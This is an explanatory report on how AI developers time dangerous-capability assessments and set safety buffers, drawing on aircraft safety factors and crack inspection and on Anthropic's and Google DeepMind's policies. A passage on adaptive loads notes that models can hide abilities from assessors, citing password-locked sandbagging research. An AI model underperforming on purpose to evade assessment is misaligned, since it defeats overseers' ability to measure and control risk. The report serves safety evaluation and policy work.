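Partial scores can still fail to show that a model lacks only one skill, because a model that gets stuck at step 12 never attempts steps 13 to 32. Testers can check those later steps by starting the model at each step in turn, with the earlier ones already done for it. If it succeeds at all but one or two, the developer should plan for the next model to complete the attack. Testers also need complete runs, since a model may manage each step separately but lose track of the attack as a whole.

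When a test result does rise suddenly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone calls the rise emergence. These include using a continuous score, separating easy tasks from hard ones, and varying the prompts. The checks help a developer forecast the next rise, but running them is no reason to delay safeguards if the model can now complete the attack.

When every model scores zero on a task even with partial credit, the most practical test available is to fine-tune the current model, as Snell and colleagues did. If modest fine-tuning produces some success, a somewhat stronger model may succeed without it. Testers should also retry enhancements that failed on earlier models.

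Testing more often matters most as a model nears the point where its success rate rises steeply. Suppose the failure rate per step halves every six months, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Six-monthly tests would show the complete attack succeeding 0.1%, 3%, 19% and 44% of the time. If the capability threshold were 25%, the model would be below it at the third test and far above it at the fourth. An extra test midway between those two would show 32%, so the developer would learn three months sooner that the model had crossed the threshold, when it was 7 percentage points over instead of 19.

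## How engineers set safety factors and inspection intervals

Aircraft engineers also have to decide how far below the danger point to stay and how often to check. They use a factor of safety to set the margin and predictions of how fast cracks grow to set the inspection interval. Some writers on AI recommend copying these methods.

### The factor of 1.5 in aircraft

Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* defines the limit load as the largest load that designers expect any aircraft in the fleet to meet in its lifetime, so it is already an extreme load. For large aircraft, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires designers to multiply the limit load by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure must be strong enough to carry.

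*Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history written for the US Air Force, traces the 1.5 safety factor for aircraft to opinions that engineers revised as flight data came in, rather than to a theory. In the 1920s engineers assumed that aircraft rarely met more than half the load their designers had allowed for, a factor of 2. Then, in a 1924 test, James Doolittle pulled up sharply in an army fighter and subjected it to a load of 7.8 times its weight. The designers had allowed for 8.5, so the true factor was about 1.1.

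Two reports from around 1930 drew different conclusions from the same measurements, which showed the load on a fighter's tail reaching two thirds of the design load. The first assumed a safety factor of 2 and called for higher design loads. The second assumed 1.5 and treated the measurements as support for that factor. The Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tails in 1930 and made it a general requirement in 1934. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) states that nobody could justify the number statistically at the time, but aircraft with roughly that factor were already flying safely.

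The safety factor covers less than many engineers think. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen say it covers loads above the limit, the bending that such loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the calculation assumed. They exclude errors in the calculation, bad design, variation in materials and faulty manufacture, which engineers have to control separately. Others have disagreed about what it covers. When an Air Corps official considered lowering the factor in 1939, it was kept on the grounds that it covered inaccurate stress analysis, among other things.

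An AI developer can make the same mistake by counting its margin twice, as when one team relies on 15 spare points to cover measurement error and another relies on the same points to cover headroom.

Zipay and colleagues also object to spacecraft engineers' habit of using a safety factor of 2 instead of testing a part. A large factor can't make up for misunderstanding how the part carries its load. Similarly, a developer that assessed its model without tools or repeated attempts can't fix the assessment by widening the margin, because it doesn't know how many points they would have added.

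Even a well-tested safety factor doesn't cover every load. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in turbulence far beyond its design limit. In 1985 a Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and survived forces of up to 5 g. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save about 4% of an aircraft's structural weight. It would also make a structural failure about four times as likely, according to a simple model from Zipay and colleagues that places the limit load three standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve.

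### Why the same factor can mean different risks

That last calculation needed the spread of the loads as well as the factor. Engineers combine the two in the reliability index, β. Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, gives it for a load and a strength that vary independently:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

If both follow a bell curve, the chance of failure is the share of a bell curve more than β standard deviations below its mean. JCSS's *Reliability Analysis Principles*, part of a model code for structural engineers, uses the same relation. The mean load is always 100 in this table.

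| Mean strength | Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of load | Factor | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 150 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 250 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.3% |

The first two designs have the same factor, but the second is about 30 times as likely to fail. When strength and load each vary by 20% of their mean, as in the last two rows, the designer needs a factor of about 2.5 to get the risk back down to 0.3%. (These factors compare averages. Aviation's 1.5 starts from an extreme load, so the failure rates in the table don't describe real aircraft.)

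Beyond some point, a larger safety factor barely reduces the chance of failure. Elishakoff shows that β cannot exceed the mean strength divided by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 40% of the mean, β stays below 2.5 and the chance of failure stays above 0.6%, however large the factor. The 0.6% figure assumes a normal distribution, which allows even negative strengths. But more generally, multiplying a poorly known quantity by a safety factor leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

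The safety factor needed also depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the strength is fixed and only the load varies. If the load follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, a factor of 1.3 gives a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. If it follows an exponential curve, where small loads are common but very large ones remain possible, a factor of 2.3 still leaves a 10% chance of failure. Gains from new scaffolds look more like the second case, since most scaffolds add little and a few add tens of points.

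Building designers now choose an acceptable chance of failure first and derive the safety factors from it. Larsen and Raju report that the US steel code is based on a reliability index of 3.0 for members such as beams and 4.5 for the connectors that join them. On a bell curve, these correspond to failure chances of about 1 in 740 and 1 in 300,000. US standards also set stricter targets where failure would have worse consequences, from about 1 in 8,000 a year for structures that endanger few people to 1 in 10 million a year for essential facilities. Calibrating the factors for steel buildings took seven years. NASA had set no target for the chance of structural failure when Larsen and Raju wrote.

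*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests a similar approach for AI, in which deciding how much risk is acceptable would help set the capability thresholds. It describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, but one that is easier to evaluate. A developer following this approach would have to state the acceptable probability of a model passing the threshold unnoticed before arguing about how many points of margin to leave.

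### Inspecting for cracks

A strong part can still weaken with use. Repeated loading produces fatigue cracks in metal, and these grow until the part breaks. Since 1978, according to FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, the US aviation regulator has required new types of aircraft to meet damage-tolerance rules, which assume that cracks will occur and aim to find them in time. FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) describes how manufacturers can comply. In outline, they do the following:

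1. Establish the smallest crack that inspectors can reliably find.
2. Calculate the critical crack, beyond which the part could no longer carry the limit load.
3. Predict how long a crack takes to grow from the first size to the second, using tests and measured loads.
4. Schedule inspections at a fraction of that time.

Suppose inspectors can reliably find cracks once they reach 2 mm, the critical length is 32 mm, and a crack doubles in length every 2,000 flights. A 2 mm crack would take four doublings, or 8,000 flights, to become critical. A common military rule sets the inspection interval at no more than half that time, so inspectors would look at least every 4,000 flights.

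AFGROW's *Slow Crack Growth Structure*, from a handbook on damage tolerance, explains a factor of two on crack growth as an allowance for variation in materials, manufacturing and inspection reliability. In its example, the factor is just enough to cover either a crack that grows twice as fast as predicted or inspectors missing a crack once, but not both.

Each part of the method has a counterpart in AI:

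| Aircraft | AI model |
|---|---|
| Smallest crack that inspectors reliably find | Capability at which a test reliably reaches the alert threshold |
| Critical crack | Capability threshold |
| Growth per flight | Capability growth per month |
| Time between inspections | Assessment interval |
| Repair | Stronger safeguards |

The analogy is weakest for repair. An airline can ground a cracked aircraft until mechanics fix it, and the crack doesn't grow in the meantime. A model usually stays in use while the developer builds safeguards, and its users keep finding ways to get more out of it. Unless the developer withdraws the model, the developer has to subtract the time needed to build safeguards before dividing the remaining time by two.

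Larch, the invented model, has an alert threshold of 50 and a capability threshold of 60. At 0.6 points a month, it would take almost 17 months to grow the 10 points between them. Subtracting four months for safeguards and halving the rest gives a seemingly comfortable interval of just over six months, which is about what the company used.

The calculation fails because the tests did not reliably detect when a model had reached 50. In January, Larch scored 10 points below what a skilled user could reach, so with the same errors a model could reach 60 before it scored 50. This is like an inspection that can reliably find a crack only once it has reached the critical size, and no interval would have been short enough. An alert threshold of 40 would have offset the 10-point error and made the six-month interval reasonable, and Larch would already have triggered it in January.

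A new part has no visible crack, so engineers can't time its first inspection from one. In the Federal Register (1998), the FAA described timing that inspection by the growth of a manufacturing defect likely to escape quality control. An AI developer can similarly assume that its testers underestimated the model's capability by as much as testers usually do, and project growth from the corrected, higher level instead of from the test score.

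Manufacturers must also state a limit of validity, beyond which their evidence no longer supports the maintenance programme. This limit is in effect the aircraft's working life. An AI assessment could carry an expiry date for the same reason, even if nobody has noticed any capability growth.

Engineers can't rely on inspection when nobody can reach the structure. Larsen and Raju explain that engineers usually certify spacecraft for the whole mission because they can't inspect or repair them during it. The designers of the International Space Station used slightly more cautious assumptions than those for other spacecraft because, as Zipay and colleagues note, it would spend more than 15 years in orbit under loads that nobody could foresee. An open-weight model is more like the space station than an airliner because its developer can't recall it.

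### Margins for ignorance and for planned changes

Toxicologists often set a safe dose for people from experiments on animals. They usually take the highest dose at which the animals showed no harm and divide it by ten, because people may be more sensitive than the animals. Then they divide by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. A harmless dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in rats becomes a limit of 0.5 for people. If important studies are missing, regulators may divide further. The tens are conventional round numbers, and toxicologists can replace them when they have better data on a particular substance.

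This approach is useful for AI because each factor covers one named gap in knowledge. A developer could set one allowance for headroom and another for growth, and reduce either when it had better evidence. It could divide effective compute by ten, but dividing a test score by ten wouldn't make sense because points on a test have no fixed size. The allowance would still run out, because effective compute keeps growing after the assessment, whereas a chemical doesn't become more poisonous after the experiment. At the rough growth rates given earlier, 16x to 100x a year, a tenfold allowance in effective compute lasts only six to ten months.

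US rules for small aircraft (eCFR) require a special safety factor wherever a critical design value is uncertain or a part is likely to deteriorate. If several special factors apply, the designer uses the highest. Toxicologists instead multiply their factors together. For AI, using only the highest factor would be too lenient, because headroom and later growth can both use up the same margin.

Manufacturers of medical software that uses AI may want to update it after approval, and a full application for every update would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets them include a predetermined change control plan for planned updates in their marketing application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

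A predetermined change control plan describes the intended modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). Other changes can still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

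An AI developer could write such a plan for a longer memory or a new tool. Before release, the developer would name the change, the tests it will run and the score above which it will do a full assessment. This would have helped with the update that gave Larch a memory in June, but not with the scaffold that an outsider published in September, because the plan covers only changes the developer makes itself.

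### Whether the analogy holds

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes that developers adopt the engineers' approach by demonstrating a margin of safety between the current model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities, including one that gains them through a scaffold. Developers would measure this margin on component tasks or on stand-in tasks of varying difficulty. As an engineering example, the paper cites critical fasteners, which can have a safety factor of 4 or more. Where a margin that large is impractical, it recommends more frequent inspections, additional controls and pessimistic assumptions about the worst case.

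*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a related proposal called SAIOP. According to that proposal, a capability threshold alone can't stop an AI from going rogue, and AI also needs a "safe operating limit" based on capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics. Aircraft have operating limits as well as a safety factor, but pilots can read speed and acceleration from instruments, and nobody has comparable instruments for society or ethics.

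One argument against the analogy between aircraft and AI safety margins is that aircraft engineers have a record of failures to learn from. They have measured loads over many flights and studied the aircraft that broke up. AI developers have no comparable record of models that passed a dangerous capability threshold and caused a catastrophe, so they can't check whether a given margin leads to disaster once in a hundred cases or once in a million.

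Aviation also adopted its factor of 1.5 without good statistics, as defenders of the analogy can point out. But the Air Corps could observe many aircraft flying with that factor, and it could tolerate some failures and learn from them. A developer can't set its margin for biological weapons by waiting to see which margins are too small. It can instead study less harmful errors, such as how far outsiders' later results exceeded its forecasts.

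AI developers also face loads that adapt. Attackers, unlike storms, look for the scaffold and task on which a model does best, and they can share what works. Models can also hide abilities from an assessor, which isn't a problem when inspecting metal for cracks. Researchers have trained models to do this unless the prompt contains a password. The formula for β treats load and strength as independent draws from known distributions, which describes an attacker poorly. The idea of a limit load transfers better because it already refers to the worst case in the whole fleet. For AI, the worst case is the best result any user is likely to get, which may be far above the average.

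Of the inputs engineers use to set inspection intervals, AI developers have only part of one, the growth law. Engineers can measure crack growth in repeatable laboratory experiments under known loads, while AI developers have trends that may change without warning. On the capability scale discussed earlier, the rate of progress almost doubled in 2024. That alone would have used up the engineers' factor of two, leaving no margin for a missed detection. Sudden gains from elicitation, such as Claude Opus 4.5's on CORE-Bench, are even harder to schedule for, because an interval based on a monthly rate doesn't account for them.

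Engineers themselves have doubts about safety factors. Elishakoff quotes one who thought it absurd to refine stress calculations and then compare the results with a crude permitted stress. Engineers get that stress by dividing doubtful figures for the material's strength by "still more dubious empirical numbers called safety factors". Elishakoff adds that the factor serves as a kind of personal insurance for design companies. A standard margin for AI could likewise protect a company that had followed the rule, even if the margin was too small. Better statistics wouldn't remove every problem, because, as Broccardo and Royset point out, two systems with the same chance of failure can fail in different ways and with different severity. Similarly, two AI models can have the same chance of exceeding their thresholds even if one would do so by one point and the other by thirty.

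These objections rule out copying the numbers. Neither 1.5 nor 10 has a special meaning for test scores, and a failure probability calculated from a bell curve would look more precise than it is. The crack-growth method applies better to AI because it requires a developer to state what its tests reliably detect, how fast capability grows and how long a repair takes. Developers can also inspect more often where the margin is thin without having a record of catastrophes. They need only a cautious estimate of growth and an assessment that is practical to repeat.

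## Setting the interval between assessments

AI companies have set assessment intervals by growth in effective compute and by calendar time. A longer interval of either kind allows more overshoot, which is how far a model passes a threshold before the next assessment detects it. If a developer assesses a model after every *k*-fold increase in effective compute, a model that crosses the threshold just after one assessment can reach almost *k* times the effective compute at which it crossed by the next. If the crossing is equally likely anywhere in the interval on a logarithmic scale, the typical overshoot is a factor of √*k*, or 2x for a fourfold interval.

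### The rules companies wrote

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic said the regular tests were meant to limit overshoot. If a model passed the next danger level during training, Anthropic planned to lock down access to the weights immediately and then revise the policy, perhaps by testing more often. For more dangerous future models, it suggested that testing after every doubling of effective compute might be appropriate.

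OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The intervals usually given for their first versions are 2x effective compute for OpenAI, and 6x effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress for Google DeepMind.

Anthropic kept the 4x rule when it rewrote its policy in October 2024, but extended the interval from three months to six. It later said the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The new policy also split assessment into two stages, starting with a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment. Anthropic defined this as 4x effective compute on automated tests in relevant domains, or six months of accumulated elicitation gains. Only a model that met one of these conditions needed a full assessment, although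 the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order one anyway.

Comparing each model with the last one fully assessed, instead of the last one released, counts all the growth since that assessment. Suppose three releases in a row each gain 1.7x. Each step is small, but the total gain is 4.9x, so the third release needs a full assessment. A company that compared each release only with the one before would never reach its trigger through steps this small.

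The officer could also shorten the interval if a model came out just below a threshold, limiting further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were in place.

### Converting growth into days

To compare an interval in effective compute with one in months, a developer needs an estimate of growth. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, a *k*-fold increase takes

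*t* = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*) years

A footnote in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, gives two values of *g*. If training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, effective compute grows 9x. If progress is twice as fast, two years' growth happens in one year, and effective compute grows 81x. Anthropic uses these numbers to illustrate a definition, not as measurements. The table also includes 16x, the lower of the rough estimates given earlier.

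| Interval | At 9x a year | At 16x a year | At 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 115 days | 91 days | 58 days |
| 4x | 230 days | 183 days | 115 days |
| 6x | 298 days | 236 days | 149 days |

The formula can also be used to calculate how much effective compute grows over a given interval. At 9x a year, it grows 1.7x in three months and 3x in six. At 81x a year, it grows 3x in three months and 9x in six.

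When a policy has both a time limit and a growth trigger, the growth rate determines which comes first. Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, the six-month limit would come before a 4x increase unless growth exceeded 16x a year. Under the 2023 rule, which had a three-month limit, growth would have to exceed 256x a year for the 4x trigger to come first, so that trigger looks almost redundant.

Effective compute grows much faster during a single training run than the yearly trend suggests. A 100-day run might end with ten times the effective compute of the last model the company assessed. If the run uses compute at a steady rate and capability rises in proportion to the compute used so far, the new model reaches 4x the assessed model's level on day 40 and 6x on day 60. At 9x a year, growing from 4x to 6x would take 67 days, but in this run it takes 20.

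An assessment that starts on day 40 and lasts a month ends on day 70, when the model is at 7x. The company then has a result for a much weaker model than the one it is training. It would also have used up the 6x safety buffer that Anthropic was aiming for in 2023, which was meant to let training continue during the tests. A developer in this position can pause the run, start testing earlier or test faster. (Real runs are less regular than this. Anthropic warned in 2023 that performance may not rise in line with compute in the middle of training.)

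### A model that stayed under 4x

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 without running its full assessment protocol, because the model had less than 4x the effective compute of its predecessor. But the model scored 64% on the company's internal programming test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus.

Both facts can be true if programming scores rise very steeply with compute. Under the earlier conversion, a 26-point gain corresponds to less than a 4x increase in effective compute only if tenfold compute adds more than 43 points. That is possible in the steep middle of an S-curve. If tenfold compute added 20 points, the same gain would correspond to about a 20x increase.

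The other possible explanation is that Anthropic's measure of effective compute barely reflected the improvement in programming. The 2023 policy gave prediction error on text as an example of such a measure, and that error may change little when post-training makes a model better at finding and fixing bugs. The public figures don't show which explanation is right.

The release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with the rule, and nothing suggests that the model was close to a dangerous threshold. But the case shows that a large gain in one skill can fail to trigger an assessment. Anthropic's later requirement to use tests in "risk-relevant domains" made this less likely, as long as the company didn't average scores across domains. For further protection, a developer can also set a fixed trigger, such as a full assessment whenever the score on any relevant test rises by 15 points.

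### An assessment three days late

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed its most recent assessment three days after the three-month deadline. It said its teams had used the time to improve their elicitation, which improved the results. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months and clarifying how to measure it, which had been ambiguous.

The three-day delay was trivial, since effective compute grows by less than 2% in that time at 9x a year, and by less than 4% even at 81x. Doubling the interval was a much bigger change, because it lets effective compute grow by a further factor of 1.7 between assessments at 9x a year, or 3 at 81x.

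Whether that was a good trade depends on how the testers used the extra time. Some of Anthropic's earlier assessments lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which can improve performance as much as a severalfold increase in training compute. If three more months of work prevent even part of such a shortfall, they reduce the uncertainty about a model by more than 1.7x. The argument is weaker at a growth rate of 81x a year, because the extra growth is larger while the benefit of better elicitation stays the same.

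A rule that sets an interval between assessments should specify which events start and end it. A three-month interval can run from the start of one assessment to the start of the next, or from one finished report to the next. If testing takes a month, a company that counts from start to start can be relying on a result for a model it began testing four months ago.

### Reports every three to six months

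Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026 and dropped the 4x trigger. Under version 3.0, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's released models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It describes the models' capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. The first report came out in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on unreleased models.

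Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis of any newly released model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no numerical threshold for this. Anthropic also continues to test individual releases and publishes the results in documents called system cards.

Anthropic gave no separate reason for dropping the 4x trigger when it announced version 3.0, but some of its general reasons apply. Its capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly, so the results no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, though they didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time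 they finish. A fixed trigger for starting an assessment doesn't make the assessment conclusive or ensure that it finishes in time.

Anthropic also argued that one company can't keep the overall risk low by stopping while its competitors continue. This was its main reason for turning several of its earlier commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. This argument applies less to the interval between assessments, since a company can measure its own models regularly whatever its competitors do.

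In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI policy research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund welcomed the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models and explaining the company's decisions. They worried mainly that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable, and that it would still largely report on itself, with independent review required only in narrow circumstances.

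The worry about self-reporting also applies to the interval. Under the old rule, an employee who measured a 5x increase could point out that a full assessment was due. Now that the standard is "significantly more capable", the employee can only disagree with a manager who thinks the model doesn't meet it. A number fixed in advance also lets a later reviewer check whether the company kept its promise.

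The old trigger was less objective than it looked, though. Anthropic calculated effective compute itself, had not committed to a method, and could get very different answers depending on the tasks it chose. It also had a reason to prefer a low answer. Williams and Freund describe a similar problem with the old capability thresholds: crossing one meant expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had done so. Outsiders lost less than it seems when Anthropic dropped the number, because they had never been able to check it. A number calculated by a published method would have been a better replacement.

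Under the calendar schedule, Risk Reports since July 2026 have had to cover Anthropic's models only up to a cutoff date, which can be 30 days before publication. A model released the day after the cutoff might not appear in a Risk Report for seven months, unless Anthropic judged it significantly more capable. In that time, effective compute would grow 3.6x at a rate of 9x a year, or 13x at a rate of 81x a year.

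### When progress speeds up

An assessment trigger based on effective compute adjusts automatically when progress accelerates. If effective compute goes from growing 9x a year to 81x a year, a 4x trigger is reached every 115 days instead of every 230. With a fixed six-month schedule, the same acceleration raises the growth between assessments from 3x to 9x, unless someone notices and shortens the interval.

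This became a practical concern in November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold its policy sets for AI research that doubles the pace of progress. The company based this "on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it said that the model probably had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and neither shows that effective compute is growing 81x a year. But a company that expects the pace of progress to double should check whether its assessments would still be frequent enough.

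A developer also can't count on noticing an acceleration quickly. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic admitted it had not always recognised a significant acceleration straight away and might not in future. The company was considering revising its policy again to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

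### Choosing an interval

One way to choose the interval is to work backwards from the capability threshold. Suppose a company estimates that its model would reach the threshold at 10 times its current effective compute. A full assessment takes one month and the safeguards take four, so the company needs about 152 days of warning.

At 9x a year, the model would take 383 days to grow 10x. Subtracting the 152 days needed for tests and safeguards leaves about 230 days, in which the model would grow 4x. At 81x a year, the model would grow 10x in 191 days, leaving only 39. Doubling the speed of progress therefore cuts the interval by more than four fifths, because the tests and safeguards take as long as before. These figures include no headroom or allowance for measurement error, so a careful company would test sooner still.

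It takes a lot of staff time to test that often. If a full assessment takes 20 staff-weeks and a quick set of automated tests takes one, the company could run the quick tests every month. It could then do a full assessment when the quick tests show a 4x increase, or after six months at the latest.

| Schedule | Growth between full assessments, at 9x a year | At 81x a year | Staff-weeks per year |
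|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment every six months | 3x | 9x | 40 |
| Full assessment every month | 1.2x | 1.4x | 240 |
| Monthly screening, full assessment at 4x or six months | 3x | 4.3x | 52 at 9x, 72 at 81x |

When growth is 9x a year, screening adds 12 staff-weeks without changing when full assessments happen, because the six-month limit is reached first. When growth is 81x a year, screening halves the growth between full assessments and takes less than a third of the staff time that monthly full assessments would. The company therefore spends a little extra staff time to protect against an acceleration it might not otherwise notice.

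In 2023, Anthropic proposed a version of this in which a model would first take a simple multiple-choice test and go on to more thorough tests only if it did well. This works while the quick test is hard enough that some models fail it. Once every new model passes, as happened with Anthropic's quick biological tests, every model needs a full assessment and the quick test saves no work. The company then needs a harder screening test.

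A screening test that misses real growth is more dangerous. At 81x growth a year, if the company in the table misses the increase once and catches it a month later, the growth between full assessments rises from 4.3x to 6.2x. Repeating the test helps if the miss was due to chance, but not if the test measures programming and the model has improved at virology, or if the testers use a scaffold that holds the model back. The six-month limit protects against growth that the test repeatedly misses, so a company shouldn't drop it merely because its screening results show little growth.

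More frequent testing also stops being enough when the safe interval approaches the time an assessment takes. If each assessment took a month and the interval were 39 days, testers would barely finish one before starting the next. The company would have to test faster, prepare safeguards in advance or slow development.

In late 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company didn't present the delay as a way to fix its testing schedule. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a law that would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Such a rule would tie the assessment to a decision instead of a date. But a new model can't be tested before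 it is trained, so a company would have to forecast the model's capabilities, then run tests during training to check the forecasts.

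## Setting the buffer below a capability threshold

However often a company tests a model, it has to decide in advance which result will make it act. If it waited until the model reached the capability threshold, it would have no time to build safeguards. It therefore sets an alert threshold, which is a lower score on a test that stands in for the real danger. The safety buffer is the gap between the alert threshold and the capability threshold.

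Google DeepMind's early warning evaluations have alert thresholds that are meant to flag a model that may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

A company can't measure a buffer below a vague threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind made several of its thresholds less precise between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. For AI that speeds up AI research, version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, and a company can estimate how far a model is from that. Version 3.0 mentions only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is too vague for such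 an estimate.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In 2023 Anthropic aimed to set its alert thresholds 6x below the levels that worried it, measured in effective compute. The only reason it gave was that 6x is larger than the 4x between assessments, so training could continue while the tests ran. A model that just misses the alert has about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. By the next assessment it can reach about two thirds of that level, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for growth during the tests.

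That sum includes no allowance for better scaffolds or prompts. Anthropic accounted for known techniques separately by counting a model as dangerous if post-training at less than 1% of its training cost would make it dangerous. It also suggested that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer because elicitation keeps improving.

Anthropic then turned the buffer into a test score. For models that might survive and spread on their own, it drafted five easier tasks, such as writing a program that copies itself to poorly protected computers. Each should take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected someone could easily improve on a 10% success rate. Passing at least half the tasks triggered the alert. Anthropic chose that figure to create the buffer, but published no calculation linking it to 6x.

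The table shows how sensitive this rule is, assuming five equally hard tasks and independent tries. The model has to pass three of the five.

| Success rate per try | Chance of passing a task | Chance that the alert goes off |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model with a 10% success rate would fail to trigger the alert about a quarter of the time. With 20 tasks, this would happen only about 5% of the time. Anthropic described its five tasks as placeholders, but a company that used so few would lose part of its buffer to chance.

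If the alert went off, Anthropic would have to put the next level of security in place before training continued. If that security wasn't ready, training would pause while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the security was ready. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it planned to stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

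### Having to show that a model is below the threshold

Under the 2023 rule, Anthropic could carry on unless a test gave a warning. By May 2025 Anthropic had put the burden of proof on its testers, who had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible enhancements. They had to do four things:

1. Identify the most likely and most harmful ways of misusing the model, and argue that they had left no substantial risk untested.
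2. Give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that it had not failed because of a flaw in the test.
3. Try to elicit those skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, using a version of the model without safety training that might hide them.
4. Forecast how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full assessment.

If the testers couldn't do this, the company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It would add the stronger safeguards and then check that the model didn't need the level above.

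The two rules treat an inconclusive test differently. Larch, the invented model, scored 45 when its alert threshold was 50, so a rule like the one from 2023 would pass it. But Larch was only 15 points below the capability threshold of 60, and the allowances for error, headroom and growth came to 16. Under the other rule, its testers could not have shown that it would stay below the capability threshold, so the company would have had to act in January.

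The weak point of the 2025 standard is that Anthropic did not define "surprising". Someone who expects scaffolds to improve quickly will demand a much larger margin than someone who doesn't, and both can claim to follow the policy. The forecasts were also informal, and Anthropic said it would have to improve them before relying on them to judge risk. Past gains give some guidance. After several cases in which a new scaffold raised a released model's score by 20 points or more, a developer can't reasonably call the next such gain a surprise.

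For AI research, Anthropic set its alert at an easier skill instead of a lower score. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours on its own, the company considered that enough to rule out both of its thresholds for automating research. A model that could complete them would need the full tests. This kind of alert requires no conversion into effective compute, but it stops being useful once models pass it. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about three and a half hours, which is within that range.

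### Building a buffer step by step

Effective compute is a convenient unit for building a buffer because successive gains multiply. If a company carries out a full assessment after every 4x increase, the buffer has to cover at least 4x. Someone may also improve the model after the test. Most of the enhancements in the survey by Davidson and colleagues were worth more than 5x, and many more than 20x, so 5x to 20x is a moderate allowance for such improvements. Multiplying the two gives a buffer of 20x to 80x.

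The company also needs time to respond. If an assessment takes one month and work on safeguards takes another four, effective compute that grows 9x a year will grow 2.5x in that time. Finally, the score may be too low by chance. On a test where a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, an error of 5 points is equivalent to a 3.2x difference in compute.

| Allowance | Factor | Total, small enhancement | Total, large enhancement |
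|---|---|---|---|
| Growth until the next assessment | 4x | 4x | 4x |
| Enhancements after the test | 5x or 20x | 20x | 80x |
| Five months to respond | 2.5x | 50x | 200x |
| Measurement error | 3.2x | 160x | 630x |

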